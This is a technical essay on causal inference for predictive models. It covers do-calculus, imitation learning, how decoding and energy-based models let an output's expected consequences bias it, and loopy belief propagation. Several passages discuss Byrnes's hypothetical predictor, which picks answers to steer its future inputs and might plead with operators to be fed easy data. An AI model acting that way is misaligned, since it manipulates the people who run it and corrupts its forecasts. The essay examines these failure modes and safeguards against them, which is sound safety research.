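The simplest consequence for a predictor is that the do-calculations still hold once the output is known. If a coin decides who gets a drug, the distribution of outcomes among patients who received it equals the distribution under do(drug). Correa and Bareinboim derive this equality formally. If the random assignment depends on the context, the equality holds among cases with the same context.

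Before the draw, the σ-calculus gives the expected result of the whole sampling policy:

P(y; σ) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(x | z) × P(z)

Here σ is the policy, P*(x | z) is the probability that it draws x given z, and the sum runs over outputs and contexts. In the version where only the expert sees the location, the model copies the expert's frequencies and opens the box the clue points to in 90% of rounds. It therefore finds the prize in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of rounds. Always following the clue would raise this to 90%, while the model's predicted success rate is 100%.

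The requirement to keep the whole context in z matters in practice. Correa and Bareinboim give a case in which an equality between the two regimes holds when the observations include a variable that the new policy depends on, but fails when that variable is omitted. The same problem arises when a chat system drops the start of a long conversation. Its earlier replies depended on the missing text, so they are now real evidence about it.

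Correa and Bareinboim re-examine a known example with two treatments in sequence and an observation between them. The effect of fixing both treatments in advance can be computed from observational data. If the second treatment instead depends on the observation, the effect cannot be computed from that data, though earlier literature held that it could. A language model in conversation is in the second case, because each reply depends on what the user has just written. Logged conversations might therefore let an analyst compute the effect of a fixed script, but not the effect of letting the model respond.

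### Computing the right answer from a log

A failed test rules out plain conditioning, but a longer calculation may still recover the effect. An effect is identifiable if all models that fit the graph and imply the same distribution over the logged variables also imply the same effect. If it isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind won't help.

The usual calculation is back-door adjustment. Pearl's criterion asks for a set of recorded variables z that blocks every back-door path from x to y and contains no effects of x. Then

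P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

The earlier expert finds the prize 80% of the time, and conditioning gives 0.8. If the log also records where the prize was, we can adjust for location, even though the model won't see it when it plays. Adjustment separates the rounds by location and gives each location a weight of 1/2. Choosing box 1 always wins when the prize is there and never wins otherwise, so the result is 0.5, which is correct.

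The formula requires every combination of output and context to occur in the log. A perfect expert never opens the wrong box, so the log has no rounds that show what happens when someone does. Records of skilled experts are the most likely to have such gaps, even though those experts are attractive to copy. Pearl's definition of identifiability avoids this problem by considering only distributions in which every combination has some chance of occurring.

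If the log omits the prize's location, the effect is not identifiable, because two worlds with different effects can produce the same log. In the first, a single prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the expert finds it 80% of the time. In the second, each box independently has an 80% chance of holding a prize, and people open boxes at random. Both worlds fit the graph, because an arrow permits an influence without requiring one. Both also produce the same log, with each box opened half the time and a prize found in 80% of rounds. But a model that picks a box for itself has a 0.5 chance of finding a prize in the first world and a 0.8 chance in the second.

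A hidden cause doesn't always rule out an answer. Pearl's front-door criterion covers cases where x affects y only through a recorded intermediate step m. It also requires that there be no back-door path from x to m, and that x block every back-door path from m to y. Pearl's illustration is smoking, which might cause cancer through tar in the lungs while a hidden gene influences both smoking and cancer. The effect is then

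P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(m | x) × Σ P(y | x′, m) × P(x′)

where the outer sum runs over the values of m and the inner one over all values x′ of x. For a predictor, m could be a logged record of what people did after reading its output, provided that the output affected the outcome in no other way.

*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) proves that the three rules, together with ordinary probability, can derive a formula for every effect that the graph and the observational distribution determine. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) proves the same for effects of the form P(y | do(x), z), the form used in the self-delusion test. It also gives an algorithm that returns a formula whenever one exists, so nobody has to search for a derivation by hand.

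These guarantees assume that the log records all the visible variables together. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) shows that these guarantees can fail for arbitrary collections of partial data. In its example, three tables each cover two of four variables. The tables and the graph determine the joint distribution of a pair that no table covers, but the rules of do-calculus cannot derive it. An analyst who combines separate logs therefore cannot take a failed derivation as proof that no answer exists.

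### When copying the expert works

It may be enough for a developer to know that the predictor does as well as the expert it copies, without knowing the effect of every output. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the exact graphical condition for when this can be guaranteed. An expert is imitable if some policy, computable from the log, produces the same distribution of outcomes as the expert in every model that fits the graph. Such a policy exists if and only if some set z of the imitator's inputs d-separates the action x from the outcome once the arrows out of x are removed. The imitator then copies the expert's P(x | z).

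This is the Rule 2 condition again, except that the imitator may choose which inputs to use and might have to ignore some, like the bell. If the expert and the imitator have the same inputs and no hidden cause influences the expert's action, plain copying always works.

Zhang and colleagues' main example is a model that learns to drive from drone footage. Human drivers respond to the tail light of the car in front, which is not visible from above. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the human drivers succeed every time, but a model that perfectly reproduces their behaviour given everything visible in the footage succeeds half the time.

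Being able to imitate an expert doesn't imply being able to compute an action's effect, or vice versa. If an action influences the outcome through one intermediate step and nothing is confounded, an imitator that chooses each action as often as the expert does will get the same results, even if the outcome was never recorded. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee that the results will match but can't say how good they are. They also give a front-door graph in which the effect of every action is computable, yet no policy matches the expert. In their example, the expert always succeeds and every imitator succeeds half the time.

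The criterion uses only the graph, so a failure means that no method works for every set of probabilities. Zhang and colleagues show that the probabilities in a particular log can still make imitation possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the approach to sequences of actions, which is closer to how a system writes or acts in many steps.

### Where the graph comes from

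All these tests start from a causal graph, which a trained network doesn't supply. As in the barometer example, many graphs fit the probabilities the network has learned. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning to imitate from demonstrations alone requires assumptions about the hidden causes behind them. Kaddour and colleagues warn that the assumptions in causal machine learning often can't be tested with the available data, and that some can't be tested with any data.

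The graph therefore has to come from knowledge of how the data arose. Pearl notes that its substantive assumptions lie in the missing arrows, since leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable has no direct influence on another. An inspector who is unsure can add an arrow or a hidden common cause. Extra arrows can destroy d-separation but never create it, so a predictor that passes on a graph with extra arrows also passes on the true graph, as long as the inspector's graph includes every arrow in the true one. The rules in this form also assume that the graph has no causal cycles, although researchers have extended the calculus to graphs with cycles.

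This test works best for narrow systems. Engineers building a thermostat controller can list every sensor the previous controller used and check whether the new one receives the same readings. Nobody can make such a list for text from the web. Its writers drew on memories, intentions and documents that are not in the text, so a cautiously drawn causal graph has an arrow from a hidden cause to almost every word, and the test fails almost everywhere.

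A failed test also doesn't measure the size of the error. The graph is the same for an expert who finds the prize 51% of the time and one who always finds it, but conditioning overstates the chance of a prize by one percentage point with the first and by fifty with the second.

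## Checking whether expected consequences change the output

The do-calculus test checks for hidden causes that come before an output. A predictor can pass it and still make the other error, the update from consequences, in which an output's expected effects change the probability the predictor assigns to it. Whether this can happen depends largely on how a system turns its probabilities into text, so an inspector can rule it out for some designs without running an experiment.

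### The solar-cell example

In Byrnes's example from 2019, engineers designing a solar cell ask a system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ___". They then feed it journal articles about the material it names, so that it can answer more detailed questions later. The candidates are pyrite and hematite. Articles about pyrite tend to be confusing and implausible, while articles about hematite are clear and sensible. The system has learned that its answer determines which articles come next.

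Byrnes supposed that such a system would compare whole stories about how the text might continue and pick the most coherent one. Prediction normally involves some looking ahead. For example, whether "I bought" continues with "a" or "an" depends on the noun that follows. But the pyrite story contains implausible articles, and if these count against it, the system may answer "hematite" for that reason, even though the engineers wanted the more promising material.

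Byrnes later described the choice in the harbour example in general terms, and the same choice arises here. If a system considers x likely and y unlikely, then learns that x reliably causes y, it should raise P(y) rather than lower P(x). Here x is the answer "pyrite" and y is the arrival of a confusing article about it. Byrnes thinks people often lower P(x) instead, for example when they dismiss a sudden leap in AI abilities because its consequences would be bizarre.

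### Why unobserved consequences drop out

Let a be the answer and s the article that follows it. In a directed model with the arrow a → s, the joint distribution is P(a) × P(s | a). Before any article has arrived, the probability of an answer is the sum over all the articles that might follow:

Σ P(a) × P(s | a) = P(a) × Σ P(s | a) = P(a) × 1

Some article must follow, so the probabilities P(s | a) sum to one, however strange the articles are. A longer chain of consequences can be summed out in the same way, starting with the last.

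Suppose that "pyrite" has a probability of 0.6 given the text before the blank, and that a sensible article follows "pyrite" 20% of the time and "hematite" 90% of the time.

| Answer | Articles | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| pyrite | sensible | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| pyrite | confusing | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| hematite | sensible | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| hematite | confusing | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

The two pyrite rows correctly add up to 0.6. A system that instead multiplies each answer's probability by how sensible its sequel would be, then rescales, gets 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.36) = 0.25 for pyrite.

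That is also the formula for P(pyrite | sensible articles). It would be correct if someone had already read the articles and reported that they made sense. But the system has seen no articles. It has treated its general expectation that journal articles are sensible as if it were an observation. It should revise that expectation instead. If it initially assigned a 90% probability to sensible articles, it should now assign 0.12 + 0.36 = 48%.

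An inspector can test for this by swapping the two sets of articles, so that "pyrite" now leads to the clear ones, without changing the text before the blank. The directed model still gives "pyrite" a probability of 0.6. In the system that scores sequels, the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08) = 0.87. The inspector has to make the swap in the follow-up material or in the component that predicts it. Describing the swap in the prompt would not be a clean test, because it changes the evidence about what a writer would say next.

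Human writers think about consequences. A chemist may avoid recommending pyrite because the literature on it is messy, and a predictor of what chemists write should take this into account. That foresight influenced the training data, so the 0.6 already includes it. The predictor would make an error if it adjusted the 0.6 further for articles that will appear only because it gave this answer.

### The likeliest text and a typical text

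Even with a coherent model, the text that follows an answer can affect which answer is chosen if the program generating the text does something other than sample from the model. Suppose all the articles are now equally sensible, but the literature on pyrite is more varied. One of 100 equally likely articles follows "pyrite", and one of 10 follows "hematite". Each complete text with pyrite has a probability of 0.6/100 = 0.006, and each one with hematite has a probability of 0.4/10 = 0.04. A search for the most likely text therefore returns one about hematite, although pyrite is the more likely answer. Sampling word by word gives pyrite 60% of the time, because the probabilities of the 100 pyrite texts add up to 0.6.

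Several common methods lie between these two. Low-temperature sampling raises each next-word probability to a power and rescales at every step. Power sampling raises the probability of the whole text to a power α and rescales only once. Under power sampling, an answer's weight is

P(a)^α × Σ P(s | a)^α

When α is 1, the sum equals one and the consequences again have no effect on the output. For larger α, the sum is greater when the probability is concentrated on a few continuations. With α = 2, the sum is 0.01 for pyrite and 0.1 for hematite.

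| Method | Chance of answering "pyrite" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60% |
| Likeliest next word | 100% |
| Low temperature, probabilities squared | 69% |
| Power sampling, α = 2 | 18% |
| Likeliest whole text | 0% |

Low temperature strengthens the existing preference for pyrite regardless of the articles, whereas power sampling reverses it because of them. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the same effect as an advantage for reasoning, because power sampling favours words with few but likely continuations and avoids words that seem likely at first but lead only to unlikely texts. A different paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), constructs a two-word case in which power sampling favours the less likely first word because its continuation is concentrated. This preference may steer the model away from dead ends in a mathematical proof, but in a recommendation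 or a forecast it makes the answer depend on how varied the follow-up is.

Real systems may not match the 18% in the table. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that existing samplers don't accurately reproduce the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation, so an inspector would have to measure how far a particular sampler shifts the answer.

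Beam search is an older, approximate method for finding the most probable text. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each of them, and discards all but the most probable. If it keeps only one, it commits to "pyrite" at the first step. If it keeps two, both answers remain until the search reaches the articles, and hematite is then more probable, at 0.04 against 0.006. The articles can affect the choice only if the search continues past the end of the answer. If it stops there, the later words of a long answer can still affect the choice.

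### Models that score whole texts

A next-word predictor rescales its probabilities to sum to one at every step. An energy-based model instead gives each complete text a score R and rescales once, over all possible texts:

P(text) = exp(R(text)) / Σ exp(R(any text))

Researchers call the first kind locally normalised and the second globally normalised. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) shows that the probability of a word in a globally normalised model depends on the total weight of all the texts that continue from it.

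This makes the answer depend on what follows it. Suppose the word "pyrite" contributes a weight of 6 and "hematite" a weight of 4, and ten articles could follow either word. A sensible article has a weight of 1 and a confusing one a weight near 0. If two of the pyrite articles and nine of the hematite articles are sensible, the totals are about 6 × 2 = 12 for pyrite and 4 × 9 = 36 for hematite. Pyrite ends up with 25%, the same wrong figure as before, even though this model is a coherent joint distribution. The directed form prevents the error, which coherence alone does not, because changing the scores of what follows can't change P(a) in that form.

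Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give an exact translation between the two kinds of model. The score a next-word predictor needs for a word is

q(context, word) = r(context, word) + V(context + word)

where r is the word's own score in the energy-based model and V is the logarithm of the total weight of everything that could follow. If the continuations always have a total weight of one, V is zero and the future drops out. In the example, V is ln 2 for pyrite and ln 9 for hematite.

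Training can compensate for V's effect on the output. Blondel and colleagues proved that the two kinds of model, if flexible enough, reach the same best fit to the same data, and confirmed this with very small models whose totals they could compute exactly. A globally normalised model trained on complete texts therefore answers "pyrite" as often as the texts do, because its score for the word offsets the weight of the articles. The error returns when someone builds the score from separate parts, such as a word predictor and a general scorer of how sensible an article is, or changes the articles' scores after training.

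Reinforcement learning does something similar on purpose. Developers commonly tune a language model to earn a high reward while staying close to the original model, and the ideal result has the form

P(text) ∝ P_original(text) × exp(R(text))

with R now standing for the reward. Suppose a model writes both the answer and a summary of the literature, and the reward multiplies the weight of a sensible summary by four. Pyrite's weight is then 0.6 × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8) = 0.96 and hematite's is 0.4 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1) = 1.48, so pyrite falls from 60% to 39%. The tuned model still produces one word at a time, but it now selects its answer partly for the summary that the answer allows. Its 39% is no longer an estimate of what a writer would have said.

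### Lookahead in next-word models

Blondel and colleagues argue that a perfect next-word predictor already takes the future into account through V, and that any failure to plan comes from the difficulty of learning to do this. They are replying to researchers who have argued that next-word training makes models short-sighted. In the solar-cell case, the predictor's lookahead is harmless when the model has learned from ordinary text, because it weights each possible future by how often it occurs, and these weights add up to the word's frequency.

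Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested a counterpart to Byrnes's "a" or "an" case in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Inside the larger model, the researchers found features (patterns of internal activity with an identifiable meaning) that represented "accountant" before the model had written the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold where a model had failed made it much more likely.

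The inference here is sound, even though a later word influences an earlier one. A person who wrote "an" had already decided on "accountant", and the description in the prompt is evidence of that decision, so the model is inferring a plan that came before the output. In Byrnes's scenario, by contrast, the articles about pyrite exist in the sequence only because of the output and did not influence any writer's choice of "pyrite". An inspector who finds that a model represents future text therefore also needs to know whether that text depends on the model's answer before concluding that the model makes the error.

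The evidence for longer-range planning is weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen also had the models complete rhyming couplets, the larger ones often represented a rhyme in advance but rarely shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in many open models. But most of them, including Qwen-3 models up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models up to 70 billion, relied on the last word of the previous line instead. So information that researchers can read out of a network may not affect its output.

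Other designs add lookahead explicitly. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a network that examines hypothetical continuations before it predicts the next word. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues train a model to explore several continuations internally before choosing one. If such a network learns only from the next words of fixed texts, its training still rewards the correct 0.6. The exchange of articles is worth trying on these designs because they already have a mechanism for comparing continuations.

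### Filling blanks out of order

Byrnes's system fills in blanks that may have text on both sides. A masked language model learns to do this by restoring missing words from the surrounding text. It can give both P(material | articles) and P(articles | material), but nothing guarantees that the two are consistent. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example with two words, each of which is either y or n. A model estimates that the second word is y with probability 0.9, and that if it is, the first is y with probability 0.9, so both are y with probability 0.81. The model also estimates that the first word is y with probability 0.1, and that if it is, the second is y with probability 0.1. These estimates give a probability of 0.01 that both are y, so no joint distribution fits all four.

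Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain the problem by counting free numbers. A joint distribution over texts of L words from a vocabulary of V words has V^L − 1 of them. A next-word predictor specifies exactly that many, so even an untrained one is coherent. A masked model that predicts one missing word at a time specifies L × (V^L − V^(L−1)). For two-word texts from a two-word vocabulary, that is four numbers, but a joint distribution has only three.

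An inconsistency of this kind can produce the update from consequences. Suppose a model has learned the correct conditionals for the solar-cell sentence. Given sensible articles, pyrite has a probability of 0.25, and given confusing ones it has 0.48/0.52 = 0.92. If the model fills in the type of article first and the material second, pyrite's overall chance is

0.48 × 0.25 + 0.52 × 0.92 = 0.60

and the order makes no difference. Now suppose that, with the material still blank, the model expects sensible articles 90% of the time, because most articles in its training data are sensible. Filling in the material first still gives 0.6. Filling in the articles first gives

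0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.32

Every single step looks like an ordinary prediction, but a general expectation about articles has lowered the probability of pyrite by almost half.

Such inconsistencies are common in real models. Young and colleagues took phrases such as "Brown cats", replaced one or both words to get "White cats", "Brown dogs" and "White dogs", and used seven of the eight resulting conditional probabilities to calculate the last. In two versions of the masked model RoBERTa, the calculated value and the model's own typically differed by a factor of about 2.2. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, gave different answers 14% of the time on average when the same multiple-choice question was masked in two ways. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) changed two words of a text in either order and compared the total change in log-probability along the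 two routes. The average gap was between 0.64 and 0.80 in five masked models and exactly zero in GPT-2, a next-word predictor. These figures show that the conditions for the error exist, but not how often an answer shifts towards the more plausible sequel.

Masked diffusion models start with a text of only blanks and fill in one or more at a time. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that with perfect predictions, filling one blank at a time is exact in any order. But *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) points out that with learned predictions, the same trained network gives a different distribution over texts for each rule for choosing which blanks to fill next. Open models such as LLaDA and Dream use fixed rules, for example filling the blanks where the network is most confident.

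A rule that fills the most confident blanks first could easily fill in what follows the answer before the answer itself. If the network gives the answer blank 60% for pyrite and 40% for hematite, it fills in more predictable words further on first, and the answer then has to fit them. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) identifies a separate bias in rules that draw a word and then use its probability to decide whether to keep it. These rules favour likelier words even if every prediction is correct. To get an unbiased answer, an operator can make the system fill in the answer before anything that depends on it, and choose the blank without looking at the word drawn for it.

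### The exchange about training

The commenter interstice, who objected to Byrnes's argument, described the solar-cell problem as one of output diversity. A search for the most probable sequence may look manipulative, but sampling produces "pyrite" with the probability the model assigns it, whatever text would follow. Byrnes restated the point by saying that each article about pyrite may be surprising, but the probabilities of all such articles, given the answer "pyrite", must still total 100%. Similarly, a sentence that announces a random number isn't surprising, even though any particular number is improbable.

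Byrnes accepted this for coherent distributions but expected advanced systems to use rules of thumb instead, such as picking a few specific contexts and rating how plausible each is. People who reason like this commit the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more likely than one of its parts.

interstice answered that coherence is not hard to achieve, since even a simple network trained to predict sequences represents a coherent distribution. The second argument concerned gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. If "pyrite" was easy to predict and the article after it was hard, training changes the weights to predict the article better. It has no reason to make "pyrite" less likely. Byrnes had also imagined a system that completes a sentence about EU law with a plea for help from inside a computer, because an operator might respond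 by feeding it an easily predictable string of zeros. interstice replied that the plea is a bad prediction of the next words, so training discourages it, even if it would make later predictions easier.

Byrnes agreed that training would not reward a policy of seeking easy data, but he worried about a side effect of habits that training does reward. A television viewer who recognises the start of a commercial break can predict the next frame, and has implicitly predicted the next few minutes too. Similarly, a good predictor will look for contexts that cover a long stretch of text, and may choose between them by how plausible they are as a whole. If it then works out that its own output would cause part of such a context, it could lower the probability of that output, even though training never rewarded this.

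Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, connected the problem with logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from information one already has. A system that reasons in steps considers more as it computes, and its probabilities may contradict each other until it finishes. It can detect a contradiction without determining which probability to change. The proof that coherent distributions avoid the error therefore doesn't settle whether such a system would avoid it. Demski added that a system that only learns to predict the next token from the preceding ones gains no information by looking ahead. Looking ahead could help a system that searches for explanations of its history, or one that fills blanks in both directions and uses each direction to check the other. He was still not convinced that training would encourage strategic behaviour, and wanted to see the argument made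 for specific algorithms.

The later measurements support the distinction between next-word and blank-filling models. They showed exactly zero inconsistency in GPT-2, a next-word model, and large inconsistencies in blank-filling models. The point about reasoning still applies to next-word models that write long arguments before answering. Their distribution over texts is coherent, but a text sampled from it can contain bad reasoning, such as rejecting an answer because its consequences seem odd.

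### Byrnes's safeguards and his later view

Byrnes's proposals mostly try to separate an output from the inputs it causes. Developers could fix all the training data in advance, or restore the network to its earlier state between an answer and the articles that follow it. They could also insert a "new file" marker after each answer, clear the system's short-term memory there, and check that it treats the text on either side as independent. This would work in the worked example because the sequel would be equally likely to be sensible after either answer, so it would multiply both by the same number and pyrite would stay at 0.6. Limiting how far ahead the system looks would have the same effect if the limit fell between the answer and the articles.

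These measures work for interactions that the developers know about. Byrnes found it much harder to stop a capable system from working out by abstract reasoning that someone will act on its outputs. He considered training it in complete isolation and only later using the result to answer questions. He also suggested asking what a person would most likely discover in a world without advanced AI, so that the system would not need to consider the effects of its answer. His last resort was to accept that the system pursues goals and try to give it good ones.

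By 2021 he was less worried. He described the update from consequences as one of many possible reasoning errors, and expected it to appear early in training and fade as the system learned to monitor its own thinking. His aim had also changed from 2019, when he wanted a guarantee that a pure predictor would never manipulate anyone. Even a rare error would have broken that guarantee. He was now thinking of the predictor as one component of a larger agent, and that agent's goals seemed to him the more urgent problem. In the same essay he treated self-fulfilling forecasts as a separate risk.

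There is a good case that a predictor will correct itself when the training texts contain the relevant choice. If "pyrite" fills the blank in 60% of them, a predictor that gives it a probability of 0.25 has an average logarithmic loss of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for one that gives it 0.6, and gradient descent will reduce the difference. The training texts contain no such examples of a newly discovered consequence, like the harbour master's rule, so the system has to apply what it learned elsewhere. Training on fixed texts also cannot correct for a beam search, a power sampler or a reward that developers add afterwards.

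## Running belief propagation on a graph with loops

The proof that unobserved consequences drop out relies on summing over everything that might follow. Such sums soon become too long to compute, since forty yes-or-no variables have about a trillion combinations of values. Belief propagation, an algorithm Judea Pearl described in the 1980s, avoids listing the combinations by having each variable exchange short messages with its neighbours in the graph.

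Belief propagation is exact on a tree, a graph in which only one path joins any two variables. In a graph with a loop, evidence can travel back to the variable it started from, where the algorithm counts it again. This double counting resembles self-delusion but needs a different repair, because it comes from the arithmetic of inference rather than from a mistake about who chose the output.

### Messages on a tree

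A message from variable X to its neighbour Y contains one number for each value Y can take. Roughly, it gives the probability of each value in light of the evidence on X's side of the link. In the version of Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, computing it takes three steps:

1. Multiply X's own evidence by the messages X has received from all its neighbours except Y.
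2. For each value of Y, add up the results over the values of X, weighting each by how compatible the two values are.
3. Rescale the numbers so that they sum to one.

Every message starts as a row of ones, and all variables update at the same time. A variable's probabilities are the product of its own evidence and every incoming message, rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose an observer sees the needle fall in the barometer example, whose graph is needle ← pressure → storm. The message from needle to pressure contains the probability of a fall under each pressure, 0.9 for low and 0.1 for normal. Multiplying these by the priors of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.18 and 0.08, which normalize to a probability of 0.69 for low pressure. The message from pressure to storm then gives a storm a probability of 0.65, the same as the full table gave.

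Step 1 leaves out Y's own message so that Y's evidence isn't sent straight back to Y. On a tree, evidence has no other way back, so each piece reaches each variable once. Counting the needle's fall twice would raise the probability of low pressure to 0.95, which would be right only if the needles of two separate barometers had fallen.

An unobserved consequence also sends a message to its cause, but the message doesn't change the cause's probabilities. Its entries are the sums from the earlier proof, which all equal one. In the solar-cell example, the message from the unread articles is 1 for pyrite and 1 for hematite.

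The same cancellation occurs in a directed graph with loops, because the effect's probabilities sum to one for every combination of its causes. A loop alone therefore doesn't create an update from consequences. The cancellation isn't guaranteed in a model that scores whole texts.

### Three variables in a ring

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be +1 or −1, with a link between every pair:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ exp(J(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁) + h x₁)

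The coupling J = 1 favours agreement, and h = 0.5 is evidence that x₁ is +1. The other two variables have no evidence of their own. Flipping all three signs leaves the J terms unchanged, so the probability that x₁ = +1 depends only on h. Its exact value is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 0.731.

With two values per variable, a message reduces to one number m, half the logarithm of the ratio of its two entries. The update is then

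tanh(m from X to Y) = tanh(J) × tanh(h at X + all m into X except the one from Y)

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, each link weakens the signal. The evidence of 0.5 at x₁ reaches x₂ as 0.37, x₃ as 0.27 and x₁ again as 0.21. Another 0.21 arrives from the opposite direction. The total at x₁ is now 0.91, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.91)) = 0.86, although no new evidence has come in. The next lap starts from the stronger signal.

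The right column of this table shows the same ring with one coupling changed to −1, so that one pair tends to take different values. The exact answer for x₁ is still 0.731.

| Laps completed | All couplings +1 | One coupling −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.862 | 0.543 |
| 2 | 0.891 | 0.621 |
| 3 | 0.899 | 0.590 |
| 4 | 0.901 | 0.602 |
| Settled | 0.901 | 0.599 |

In the original ring, the other variables become overconfident too. The exact probability that x₂ = +1 is 0.715, and loopy propagation gives 0.873. But double counting doesn't always produce overconfidence. In the altered ring, the evidence returns with its sign reversed and counts against the original evidence, so the result oscillates and ends up underconfident. Bolt and van der Gaag (2006), in *Decisiveness in Loopy Propagation*, found both overconfidence and underconfidence in directed graphs. In one of their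 networks, loopy propagation was overconfident after one observation, giving 0.28 where the exact probability was 0.36, and underconfident after the opposite observation, giving 0.17 where the exact probability was 0.09.

Weiss explains the settled values by unwrapping the loop. Loopy propagation on the ring gives the exact answer for a different graph, a long chain in which copies of x₁, x₂ and x₃ repeat in order and every copy of x₁ has its own evidence of 0.5. The figure of 0.901 is correct for that chain but wrong for the ring, because the ring has only one piece of evidence.

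With a single loop of two-valued variables, the error can be undone exactly. Let b be the settled probability and r the factor by which the change in a message shrinks from one lap to the next, with a minus sign if the changes alternate in direction. The correct probability is

p = b − r/(1 + r) × (2b − 1)

In the original ring, r is 0.27, and the formula corrects 0.901 to 0.731. In the altered ring, r is −0.40, and the formula corrects 0.599 to the same value. Each variable can compute r from its own incoming messages. The formula also shows that the error is small when convergence is fast. Even without the correction, the beliefs of variables in such a loop fall on the correct side of 0.5, but Weiss gives an example in which the belief of a variable attached to the loop from outside falls on the wrong side.

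### The 1999 experiments

Most useful graphs have many loops, and the theory for a single loop doesn't establish how belief propagation performs on them. In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999) compared the method's results with exact probabilities on four kinds of network.

| Network | Contents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| PYRAMID | Layers of two-valued variables with random probabilities, observed only at the bottom | Always converged, in 10 rounds on average |
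| toyQMR | Small random graphs linking diseases to symptoms | Always converged, in 9 rounds |
| ALARM | A network that medical experts built for monitoring intensive-care patients | Always converged, in 15 rounds |
| QMR-DT | A medical network of about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings | Oscillated in all four cases tried |

When belief propagation converged, its probabilities closely tracked the exact ones. On the QMR-DT network, its estimate for nearly every disease flipped between two quite different probabilities, and the correct value was sometimes outside that range.

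The size of QMR-DT did not explain its oscillation, because all four cases converged to good answers when Murphy and colleagues gave it random priors and changed nothing else. The prior probability of a disease in QMR-DT is typically around one in a thousand, whereas the toy networks drew theirs at random between 0 and 1. When the toy networks were given small priors, they oscillated too. Weak links between diseases and symptoms also caused oscillation. Small priors and weak links both make positive findings surprising, so the researchers suspected that untypical evidence was the underlying cause. They tested this by giving PYRAMID networks observations that were very unlikely under the model, but those runs still converged to accurate values, so the cause remained open.

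They suggested using convergence to check whether the method suits a problem, because oscillation shows up within a few rounds. Oscillation is a useful warning, but the method can also converge to a wrong answer, as it does on the ring with J = 1, where it settles quickly and smoothly on 0.90.

### What the guarantees cover

Mooij and Kappen, in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm*, prove conditions under which loopy propagation reaches the same result from any starting messages. ("Sum-product" is another name for belief propagation.) For two-valued variables linked in pairs, one such condition is that, at every variable,

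(number of neighbours − 1) × (largest tanh|J| on its links) < 1

In the ring each variable has two neighbours, so the left side is 1 × 0.76 and convergence is certain. The condition doesn't involve the exact probabilities, so meeting it doesn't show how close the result will be to them. It is sufficient but not necessary, so belief propagation may still converge when the condition isn't met. Strong evidence at individual variables often helps convergence, and Mooij and Kappen also derive a sharper condition that takes this evidence into account.

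More is known when all variables follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Weiss and Freeman prove in *Correctness of Belief Propagation in Gaussian Graphical Models of Arbitrary Topology* that if propagation converges, every mean is correct, however many loops the graph has, but the variances are generally wrong. In the unwrapped graph, the correct variance of a variable is the sum of its correlations with all its own copies, and propagation keeps only the first term. If the other terms are positive, the reported variance is too small. On a 25 × 25 grid with observations at about a fifth of the points, the means matched the exact ones to machine precision, while the variances had a median error of 0.018, compared with an average true variance of 0.322. A system built this way can make excellent point predictions but give unreliable confidence levels.

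For other distributions, the main result connects propagation to a quantity from physics. Define the energy of a combination of values as the negative logarithm of its weight, and the free energy of a distribution as its average energy minus its entropy. The true distribution is the one with the lowest free energy. The Bethe approximation replaces the entropy by

Σ (entropy of each linked pair) − Σ (number of neighbours − 1) × (entropy of each variable)

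The Bethe approximation to the entropy is exact on a tree. For a ring of three binary variables that always agree and are equally likely to take either value, it gives 3 ln 2 − 3 ln 2 = 0, although the true entropy is ln 2. For four such variables, all linked to one another, it gives −2 ln 2, although the entropy of discrete variables can't be negative.

Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004) show in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms* that the settled states of loopy propagation correspond to the stationary points of this approximate free energy, where its slope is zero. The literature calls these states fixed points, but they involve no forecast that affects the world. Heskes's *Stable Fixed Points of Loopy Belief Propagation* shows that every stable fixed point is a local minimum of the same free energy. Propagation therefore solves a definite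 but approximate problem.

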